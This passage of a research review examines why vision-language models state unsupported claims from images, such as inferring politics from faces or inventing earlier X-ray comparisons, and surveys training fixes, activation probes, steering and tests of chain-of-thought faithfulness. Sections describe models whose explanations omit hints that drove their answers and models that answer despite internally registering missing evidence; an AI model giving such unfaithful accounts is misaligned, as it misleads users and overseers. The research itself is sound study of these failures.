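| Conservative | 27 | 18 |
| Liberal | 23 | 8 |
| Neither | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 51 |

Of the 51 people labelled conservative, 18 (35%) are conservative. Without seeing their faces, one would expect 27%. The photograph is therefore evidence, but someone who used it to state "this man is conservative" would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

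A model that guessed only when a face got an extreme score would be right more often, but not often enough. If users in the "neither" group score midway between the other two groups on average, with the same spread, only a little over half of the 3% of users with the most conservative scores would actually be conservative.

The problem is worse for rare traits. To return to OpenAI's example, suppose 1 person in 20 is dangerous and a model could recognise dangerous people from their faces as well as this one recognises conservatives. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 33 of the 50 dangerous ones, but also 323 of the 950 harmless ones. About nine in ten of the people it flagged would be harmless.

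Weak evidence can still help someone who doesn't need to be right about any particular person. A political campaign that sends a million messages can gain from choosing recipients slightly better, and Kosinski gives elections as an example of why modest accuracy should cause concern. So these predictions can threaten privacy on a large scale even though they are too unreliable to support a confident claim about one person.

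A model asked about the politics of a man in an ordinary portrait should reply that the picture gives no good evidence of his politics. If he is wearing a campaign badge, the model can mention the badge and say that he probably supports the candidate.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Both bans have narrow exceptions. The Act also bans using AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime.

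## Why training produces these claims

Developers train vision-language models on pictures paired with text that people wrote, and they mostly judge the results by counting right answers. This unintentionally encourages unsupported claims, such as guesses about a person's politics from a portrait or a report on a scan that nobody uploaded. The text often contains more than the picture shows, a model may do nearly as well in training if it ignores the picture, and the usual scoring rewards guessing over abstaining. Researchers have tested the effect of the text by changing it and retraining models, but the argument that scoring encourages guessing rests mainly on arithmetic.

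### Captions that go beyond the picture

Many of the captions in early training sets came from crowd workers. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe collecting just over a million captions of everyday photographs this way. They told the workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future or what a person might say, and not to give people proper names. These rules did not forbid guessing someone's job or how two people were related.

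Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, looked for such guesses in another set, which has five captions for each of more than 30,000 photographs. One photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. One caption says roughly that, but the other four claim things the image doesn't show. One of those four reads "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture."

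Van Miltenburg calls these additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. For example, people sitting in a gym are described as "watching a game", older people near children as their parents, and a man in a workshop as a graphics designer. OpenAI later trained its models to refuse to make some of the same guesses, such as what job a woman in a picture has.

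The study gives examples but no overall rate, though later work suggests the habit is widespread. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found it throughout Dutch and German captions too, where women with infants were often called mothers. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) notes that workers often speculate even though the guidelines forbid it. It attributes the speculation to the task, since workers get a picture with no context and it is hard to describe a picture without interpreting it.

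A model that trains on the office photograph learns to give "boss" a higher probability for similar scenes. The data doesn't mark which caption is a description and which four are guesses. Random guesses would largely cancel out, but van Miltenburg points out that shared stereotypes can bias them all in the same direction. Models could plausibly then repeat the stereotype, but van Miltenburg did not train any to check.

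### X-ray reports that mention earlier scans

A radiologist writes "heart size is unchanged" after comparing today's X-ray with the patient's previous one. If the training set pairs that sentence with today's X-ray alone, a model learns to write it even when it has no earlier X-ray to compare.

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) measures how often reports refer to earlier exams in MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays and reports. About 76% of the reports contained at least one of 18 keywords that can signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" or "prior". The true share is probably lower, because the most common keyword, "change", also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

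Ramesh and colleagues trained a program to delete the comparisons, which reduced the number of keywords from 259,376 to 82,074, and then retrained a reporting system on the edited reports. The new system scored slightly better against reports that medical experts had edited to remove comparisons. But it chose existing reports or sentences that best matched the X-ray instead of writing its own, so cleaning the collection would help regardless of what the system had learned. They also showed the drop in invented comparisons only through examples.

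Three later studies changed the training of models that write reports word by word. These are the shares of reports that mentioned an earlier scan:

| Change to the training | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences with comparisons and train again from the start | 43.0% | About 0.1% |
| Train further on reports with some comparisons removed | 51.6% | 56.0% |
| Train further on pairs of reports, preferring the one with fewer comparisons | 51.6% | 20.9% to 27.4% |
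| Supply earlier scans and other context in training (detailed findings) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Supply earlier scans and other context in training (summaries) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

Each team searched for different keywords, so the rates are not comparable between studies.

The first row comes from *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), which describes the RadTex model. It is the clearest evidence that the training text causes the behaviour, because the invented references to earlier scans almost disappeared when the team removed sentences containing such references from that text. The model's clinical accuracy score fell by 4.0%, perhaps because removing a sentence like "the fluid has increased since the prior scan" also removes the finding that there is fluid.

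The 99.8% reduction probably overstates the improvement, though. The team deleted sentences containing "prior" or "compar", and used the same keyword search to count what remained. A sample report from the final model still describes the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance", a comparison that contains neither string.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a model that already wrote radiology reports. They had GPT-4 rewrite 19,806 reports to remove comparisons with prior exams, then trained the model on pairs of original and rewritten reports. Direct preference optimization makes the rewritten version more probable relative to the original. Since the two versions are mostly the same, the model learns mainly from the lines that differ.

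This cut the share of reports with invented references by roughly half or more. The setting that removed the most invented references also made the reports worse. Clinicians checked 33 of those reports and found a major error in 85%, compared with 64% for the original model.

Banerjee and colleagues also trained the model on the rewritten reports, which did not help, and they conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem. This seems to contradict the RadTex result, but the rewritten reports still contained many comparisons. The team had selected reports likely to contain them, and GPT-4 removed only about 60%. By the team's keyword count, 23,169 lines with comparisons remained, or 1.17 per report. The model trained on these reports produced 1.28 per report, so it seems to have roughly matched the rate in its training text, as one would expect if the text is the cause.

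In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the comparisons and supplied the earlier studies that radiologists had used to make them. They trained one copy of MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, on single X-rays and another on X-rays accompanied by other views, the reason for the scan and up to two earlier studies. They then tested both copies without this context. The copy trained with context invented far fewer comparisons, presumably because it had learned that comparisons usually come with an earlier scan, but it still invented them in about a quarter of its summaries. The team added several kinds of context together, so the earlier scans may not account for all of the improvement.

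### How little a model loses by not looking

Even if every caption described only what was visible, a model might still learn to rely too little on the picture. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the loss, the number that training minimizes. For each training answer, the loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 3.32 bits if it was 10%.

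Their Proposition 1 compares two ideal models. Call the question Q, the picture V and the answer A.

1. The best model that uses the picture gives each answer its true probability given Q and V. Its average loss is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains after seeing both.
2. The best model that ignores the picture gives each answer its true probability given Q alone. Its average loss is H(A|Q).
3. The gap between them is H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V). This is the conditional mutual information, I(A;V|Q), or how much the picture reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question.

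Suppose a training set often contains the question "Is anyone in this picture?" and the answer is "yes" nine times in ten. A model that ignores the picture does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", which averages 0.47 bits. A model that uses the picture and always gives the correct answer a probability of 100% has no loss, so using the picture reduces the average loss by at most 0.47 bits. The reduction is smaller if some pictures are too dark to tell, because then the model that uses the picture also has some loss. The maximum reduction is 1 bit if the answers are evenly split, and 0.08 bits if 99 in 100 are "yes".

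Whenever the picture reveals anything about the answer, the model with the lowest loss uses it, even if ignoring it would raise the loss only slightly. Proposition 1 therefore shows that the incentive to use the picture can be weak, but not that training will produce a model that never uses it. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language model has already trained heavily on text, so it is good at predicting answers from questions before it learns to use pictures. They suggest that it therefore has less to gain from the picture and learns to use it more slowly.

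To see how much images matter in practice, researchers gave five models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. At least one model was right without the image on 46% of the questions. Much of that could be luck, because five models get five chances at each question. On multiple-choice questions the figure was 61%, while five models guessing at random would have reached 70%. On open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, it was 17.5%.

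Seeing the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 percentage point on a medical benchmark to 77 points on questions about documents. A model needs the image to answer a question such as what the total on an invoice is. The medical figure may understate the image's value, since other models gained far more on the same benchmark in Asadi and colleagues' tests. Ahmed and colleagues cut off most models' answers after 128 tokens, which may have lowered their accuracy on hard questions. They also warn that these gains are not estimates of I(A;V|Q).

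### How a model fills in a missing picture

In Proposition 2, Ahmed and colleagues assume that training data contain no examples in which the image is missing or doesn't belong to the question. If so, the model's response to a blank image doesn't affect the loss, and training doesn't directly discourage the model from inventing an answer.

What the model then does is a separate matter, and here the proposition depends on a further assumption. Suppose the model averages over the pictures that usually come with such a question:

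p(answer | question, no picture) = sum over pictures of p(answer | question, picture) × p(picture | question)

Suppose a model is asked "What fruit is in the bowl?" and the bowls in its training pictures held apples 60% of the time, oranges 30% and lemons 10%. Without a picture, the model would assign those same probabilities to the three answers. Ahmed and colleagues simplify further by keeping only the most likely picture, so the model answers as if it had seen apples.

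That simplification works when one kind of picture is much more common than the rest. It fits less well with Asadi and colleagues' test with missing scans, where Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied from run to run, as they would if the model were choosing from a range of likely scans. Either version could explain why the invented findings leaned towards disease, since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy.

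In one experiment, the team gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B ordinary further training on questions that all came with the right image, then tested it with blank and wrong images. The share of answers that treated the image as the right one rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Accuracy with the right images also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

But the training answers were typically only about three tokens long, and a model that learns to answer that briefly may also stop mentioning problems. Just instructing the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9%, so brevity could explain much of the increase. When the team added blank and wrong images to the training, with refusals as the correct answers, the rate fell to 6.1%, which is better support for Proposition 2.

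Proposition 1 has less experimental support. It suggests that training a model to distinguish the right picture from wrong ones should reduce mirages, but when the team used only this training, the model produced more of them. The test was not decisive, because the training changed only the projector, which passes image information to the language model, and did not use the answers.

### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

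Benchmark scores, as well as training examples, influence how a model answers, because developers use the scores to compare versions of a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores reward guessing, as many school exams do.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

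Suppose a test asks for the weight of the closed suitcase and gives one point for any answer within 10% of the true weight. If "14 kilograms" has a 15% chance of being close enough, it scores 0.15 points on average. "The photograph doesn't show its weight" scores zero, although it describes the evidence more accurately.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

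p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The table compares the suitcase guess with an answer that has an 80% chance of being right:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score, 15% chance | Average score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.60 |
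| 0.75 | 3 | −2.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.50 | −1.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state how sure a model needs to be before answering. It recommends building these thresholds into the scoring of benchmarks that developers already care about, because one extra hallucination test would have little effect beside many that penalise abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

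The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether their behaviour changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes much the same argument, and adds that training can also reward answers for sounding confident and detailed. In OpenAI's missing-chart test, GPT-5 did far better than o3. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, so the result offers some indirect support for the argument, but the two models differ in many other ways.

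Sometimes the score is also the training signal. When Xi and colleagues trained MetricReasoner, the model would have received no accuracy reward for replying that the length could not be determined from the photograph.

Scoring explains why a model gives a number, but the habit of presenting that number as an observation more likely comes from captions and reports whose writers stated their guesses, or facts they knew from elsewhere, as plain fact. A grader that checks only the number doesn't reward this habit, since it gives the same mark to "14 kilograms" and "perhaps 14 kilograms, going by typical luggage". A model could therefore label its guesses without losing points, unless the test demands a bare number.

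### Real pictures that do not settle the question

Ahmed and colleagues' explanation of mirages covers absent and wrong images. The suitcase photograph, however, is a real picture of the right object, and the training data may contain many like it, so Proposition 2 does not apply.

Proposition 1 still applies, but it helps little here. Once a model has recognised an ordinary closed suitcase, further analysis of the photograph will not reveal whether it is full. The model with the lowest loss would spread its probability over the possible weights in the right proportions, which represents the uncertainty well. But its written answer gives one weight, and the reader does not see the other possibilities. The training answers determine whether it adds that the weight cannot be known from the photograph. If someone weighed every suitcase and wrote down only the result, the model learns to state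 a weight without that caveat. SpatialVLM learned to state distances in a similar way.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory, which defines errors by the prompt and response alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Likewise, "14 kilograms" can be right for one suitcase and wrong for another that looks identical. The scoring argument still holds because it depends only on the probability that the answer key lists 14.

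*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how language models handle a similar gap in text by asking questions that omitted what they referred to. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but in the 471 cases where they answered, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context only 27 times (5.7%), and 52% of the answers were wrong. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not trace this behaviour to any part of training.

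For real pictures, the best evidence about causes still comes from work on X-rays. A single X-ray cannot show whether a heart has grown since last month, and models made unsupported claims about such changes less often when researchers revised the training text or supplied the earlier scans. However, deleting comparisons from the training text taught RadTex to leave them out but did not teach it to tell the reader that it had no earlier scan.

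## Whether the model registers that the evidence is missing

A model that gives the closed suitcase's weight as 14 kilograms may have no internal sign that the weight can't be determined from the photograph, or it may have such a sign and answer anyway. Developers would have to teach the first model to detect missing evidence, but might only need to get the second to act on what it already detects.

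To look for signs that a model registers missing evidence, researchers examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a score. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, then check whether the score sorts new examples correctly. If it does, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

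### Probing for mirages

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied models that have received a picture but may be answering as they would without one. A single response can't reveal this, so the team ran each question with and without the picture. They then labelled the response to the picture by comparing the two:

- *mirage-like* if both runs gave the same answer in similar words
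- *non-mirage-like* if the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer when the picture was missing
- *ambiguous*, and left out, if the model answered without the picture but gave a different answer or used different words

A probe could do well on these labels by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the team had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. They then trained probes on pairs in which one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another led to a non-mirage-like response about the same picture.

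They report results for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on three benchmarks. They dropped a third model, GLM-4.6-flash, and a fourth benchmark, MicroVQA, because these produced too few non-mirage-like responses. The table shows how often each method chose the right label, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Model | Benchmark | Words of the response only | Linear probe | Probe on the difference between runs |
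|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probes did 1 to 13 percentage points better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the response. The smallest gain came from the smallest dataset, which had 18 responses. The probes mostly used activations from the finished response, so they can't show that the model registered anything before it answered.

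The much more impressive results in the last column come from a probe with a large advantage. It subtracts the activations without the picture from those with it, and the label depends partly on what the model did without the picture.

The labels are the main weakness. Suppose a model is asked whether a healthy patient's chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Without the X-ray, it guesses "no". With the X-ray, it examines the lungs and correctly answers "no" in much the same words. The second response would count as mirage-like, although the model used the picture. Such coincidences are common when a question has only two possible answers, as many in VQA-RAD do. The other label is doubtful too, because a model that admits a picture is missing may still misuse one it receives.

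The team tried two other labelling schemes and rejected them because the probes did worse, but that is not evidence that the labels they kept are more accurate. It would also be useful to test the model with the wrong picture, since a model that relies on the picture should often change its answer. Ahmed and colleagues point out that *Mirage Probes* has no such test.

### Two possible routes to a mirage

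Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from the text alone, using clues in the question, or it may build a false internal representation of the missing picture and answer as if it had seen it. If so, removing textual clues from benchmark questions would help with the first kind of mirage but not the second.

Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. GPT-5-mini rated 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirage-like responses as questions people would need the picture to answer, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The team also measured how much the question text alone helped Ovis, by comparing the probability it gave the right answer after reading the question with the probability after only the prompt "What is the answer?" On average, the question text raised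 this probability on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it on VQA-RAD. They infer that the model must be inventing a picture to answer VQA-RAD questions.

The model may instead tend to answer "no" to questions about disease. It could do this without imagining a picture, and the text would still be a poor guide to the right answer. One of the team's checks also failed to support their account. When they trained separate probes on questions people could answer without the picture and on those they couldn't, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%.

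Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two routes as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they did not test it causally. In a causal test, removing the activations that encode a false picture should change the answer if the model relies on that picture.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a causal test of this general kind with real pictures. The researchers ran nine models on pairs of images, such as a blue banana and an ordinary yellow one, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying only the text tokens' activations changed at most 2% of the answers. In the three larger models, copying only the image tokens' activations had the same effect as copying all the activations. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test for mirages.

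### Judging a question and answering it

He and Chen's work gives a clearer view of the gap between recognising missing evidence and acting on it. As described earlier, models rejected most unanswerable questions when asked to judge them but rarely abstained when simply asked to answer. The individual results show how large the gap can be:

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained when answering | Unanswerable: rejected when judging | Answerable: accepted when judging |
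|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

A model can score high in the middle column by rejecting nearly everything, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejected most of the answerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini is a better example, because it correctly judged about nine in ten of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. But when simply asked to answer, it abstained on only about one in eight of the unanswerable ones.

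The questions come from VAD-R, a dataset of 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, about unedited photographs. He and Chen wanted to prevent models from spotting unanswerable questions by superficial clues. In TUBench, an older test, researchers made some questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a probe given only the images identified these questions more than 99% of the time.

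He and Chen built VAD-R by having one AI model write the questions, then discarding those whose answerability a probe could predict from the wording. A second AI model checked that the remaining unanswerable questions lacked evidence. On the finished test, probes given only the question or only the image did no better than chance. A person checked the labels on 100 questions and confirmed 93.

Most of the unanswerable questions in the dataset are about details that a better photograph would show. The relevant detail is too small or blurred in 52% of them, and something hides it in 44% (a question can have more than one problem). Only 16 of the 926 require outside or non-visual information, such as the suitcase's weight.

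He and Chen then probed the two smallest Qwen models in the table by reading their activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written anything. They averaged the activations separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, and took the difference between the two averages as an "answerability direction". A new question's score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

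They found one such direction while the 3B model was judging questions, then applied it while the model was answering them. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the score ranked them correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% when the model was judging. The information was therefore available even when the model had not been asked to judge the question, but the model mostly answered anyway.

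This is stronger evidence than *Mirage Probes* provides, because the labels depend on what the photograph shows, not on how the model responds in another run. He and Chen suggest that the models answer anyway because training rewards answering, but they did not test this explanation.

### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act, trains a model to write a decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and answer. One part of the training teaches a small classifier to read the later layers' activations. Another increases the gap between the scores the model gives to A and U. A third makes the rest of the response agree with the decision, so that the model doesn't choose U and then answer anyway.

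Training the decision itself raised the 3B model's share of correct choices between answering and abstaining on VAD-R from 56.7% to 86.3%, and the 7B model's from 59.3% to 88.7%. After training, the 3B model answered 87% of the answerable questions and abstained on 86% of the unanswerable ones. Scores on three ordinary visual benchmarks fell by less than one point. Training the model to match the internal score it produced when judging, which He and Chen also tried, added less than one point to ordinary fine-tuning.

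On other datasets, however, the 3B model was barely better than chance at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It was right 54.2% of the time on TUBench and 55.4% on UNK-VQA, where always choosing "unanswerable" would score 53.8%. These datasets include geometry problems, code and edited photographs, which are hard for a small model. But the result also suggests that the signal may be specific to the kinds of question in VAD-R. The signal may indicate that a detail is small or hidden rather than that evidence is missing in general.

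### Steering a model towards abstention

Researchers can test more directly whether an internal signal matters by changing it and seeing what the model does. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues did this in *Dr. No* (2026) with LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, an older open model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few *features* from a large set (32,768 here). Each feature corresponds to a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations.

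To find useful features, the team wrote 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with the option "Unanswerable". They made 20,000 of these unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right answer from the options. They then compared questions for which the model had correctly chosen "Unanswerable" with questions it had answered correctly. At layer 24, one feature separated the two groups almost perfectly. Its average strength was 19.9 when the model was about to choose "Unanswerable" and 4.5 when it was about to give a right answer.

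That feature may represent the model's choice of "Unanswerable" rather than the lack of evidence. The comparison left out unanswerable questions that the model had answered anyway, which are the cases needed to distinguish these two possibilities.

The team steered the model by adding the three features most associated with abstention and subtracting the three most associated with answering. They made the change stronger when the abstention features were already active, to limit needless refusals. These are the results on UNK-VQA, along with two simpler methods:

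| Method | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruct the model to abstain if unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Raise the score of "Unanswerable" by 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |
| Steer with features | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

(The harmonic mean is a kind of average that is low if either percentage is low.)

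Steering raised abstentions by 17 percentage points but also made the model lose about one in six of its right answers. Steering with random features barely helped (35.6%), so the choice of features mattered. But raising the score of the "Unanswerable" option by a fixed amount worked almost as well, even though that method uses no information about whether evidence is missing. The main comparison in *Dr. No* uses a smaller increase, chosen on separate validation questions, which gives a harmonic mean of 36.3%.

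A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and counts a pair only if the model handles both correctly. Steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image, and from 37.2% to 45.5% when the answer options didn't fit the question. When only the right option was missing, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting low-confidence answers scored 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls abstention.

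They also tried the method on text, using a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, and features found separately from unanswerable maths problems. On three sets of maths questions, abstentions on unanswerable problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2% on average, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, where a model must combine facts from several passages, the harmonic mean fell from 61.1% to 59.9%. The method therefore worked on some text tasks, but they did not test whether features found with pictures also work on text.

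### Can a stated reason be trusted?

If a model's activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable while its response contains no sign of this, the response is an incomplete account of what happened inside the model. The reasons in the response may also be unreliable.

Suppose a model writes, "Judging by the shadow, it is about 4 p.m." A reader can check whether the picture contains a shadow, but can't tell whether the model used it. The model may have guessed 4 p.m. because people often take such photographs in the afternoon, then cited the shadow because explanations of the time of day usually mention one. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may reach its answer by a shortcut and add the written reasoning afterwards as a justification.

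Researchers can test this by removing the shadow and seeing whether the answer changes. Menzat, Süss and colleagues did this with ordinary objects in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). They built about 5,300 test cases from roughly 3,400 photographs, removing one object in each case with an image editor, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. If removing a surfboard lowers "beach" from 80% to 50% and raises "park" from 20% to 50%, the shift is 0.3. They then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. If explanations report what influenced the answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

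The eight open models tested showed only a weak correlation between shift and mention. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlation averaged 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other, where 0 means no relationship. When they reasoned before answering, it was lower, at 0.20 and 0.13. One might expect the opposite, because reasoning written before the answer can at least influence it.

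Some of the weakness probably comes from the test. For one model, the team had the editor redraw photographs without removing anything. When that model reasoned first, redrawing alone caused an average shift of 0.079, compared with 0.138 when the editor removed an object. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. The extra noise from redrawing may partly explain why reasoning first looked worse. Recording only whether an explanation mentions the object also tends to keep the correlation below 1, even for honest explanations. Still, explanations sometimes left out objects that had strongly affected the answer and mentioned others that had hardly mattered.

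Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied models whose reasoning mixes images with text. They altered the reasoning instead of the photograph. Altering the text changed the answers considerably, but altering the images hardly changed them, so the models largely ignored the visual evidence in their own reasoning.

### Hints that explanations leave out

Researchers can also plant a misleading hint and see whether the model reports following it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models rarely mentioned subtle hints in images, compared with explicit hints in text.

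*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) later tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about the colour of a polygon. In one example the polygon was purple, but marks on the image indicated the answer "red". The model said that the polygon was red and did not mention the marks. The test used 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without marks. When marks were added, it gave the answer they indicated in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention them. The model may not have recognised the marks as a hint, so it was not necessarily concealing their influence, but a reader would still have taken "red" to be the colour it saw.

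When the team also added a misleading hint to the text, the model followed the hints in 49 of the 50 scenes. It now mentioned at least one hint in 43 of those 49 explanations, but mentioned the marks on the image in only 8. An explanation can therefore seem to disclose what influenced the answer while leaving out the visual hint.

Small tests on newer closed models, with both kinds of hint, gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed the hints in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. It did not follow them in any of 48 questions about recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time.

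Rahimiakbar and colleagues also instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence first and acknowledge any hints. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers that followed the hints without mentioning them fell from 6 to 0, but the model followed the hints in 39 scenes both with and without the instruction. On 65 recoloured photographs, the instruction raised the share of answers that followed the hints from 83% to 95%.

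## Training models to say what the input does not show

Instructions can make a model admit more often that evidence is missing, but their effect is hard to predict. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. Telling the models to refuse if the picture lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving this instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in two InternVL models but raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

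Training can teach a model to say what its input does not show, so that this behavior depends less on the prompt. The clearest results so far are for missing or wrong pictures. Training is harder when the picture is real and shows the right object, as with the photograph of the closed suitcase.

### How TIDE works

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages partly to training data in which every question comes with the right image. Their method, TIDE, adds blank and wrong images in two stages.

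Stage 1 trains the model to match questions with images. The model receives a question and five candidate images, only one of which belongs to the question. It gives each candidate a score s, based on how similar its internal representations of the image and the question are. The loss is

loss = −log₂ [exp(s of the right image) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all five images]

If a model ignores the images, all five get the same score, the fraction is 1/5, and the loss is 2.32 bits. The loss approaches zero as the right image's score rises further above the others. This stage changes only the projector.

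Stage 2 leaves the projector alone and trains small added weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with equal weight:

| Image | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| The right image | The ordinary answer |
| A black image | "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." |
| A wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray | A refusal explaining that the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
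| An unrelated image | The same refusal |

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that adding a contrast between right and wrong images to the ordinary loss can rule out models that ignore images. However, the proof does not cover the similarity score that TIDE uses, so the support for TIDE comes from its test results. The proof instead uses a score that measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the model sees a candidate image instead of a blank one. When the team trained a model with that score, mirages stayed near their original level. The probability with a blank image is the same for all five candidates, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the training does not affect how the model responds to a blank image.

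Most of the improvement seems to come from stage 2. Stage 1 alone made mirages more common. On MMStar, a benchmark the team did not use in training, stage 2 alone reduced the mirage rate from 38.0% to 7.3%, and both stages together reduced it to 5.2%.

### What TIDE achieved and what it cost

The team applied TIDE to ten open models. They trained three of these more than once, changing only the random seed, which gave 15 configurations. They tested each configuration on 1,000 questions kept out of training, showing every question with its correct image and three invalid ones. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using captions of the images shown.

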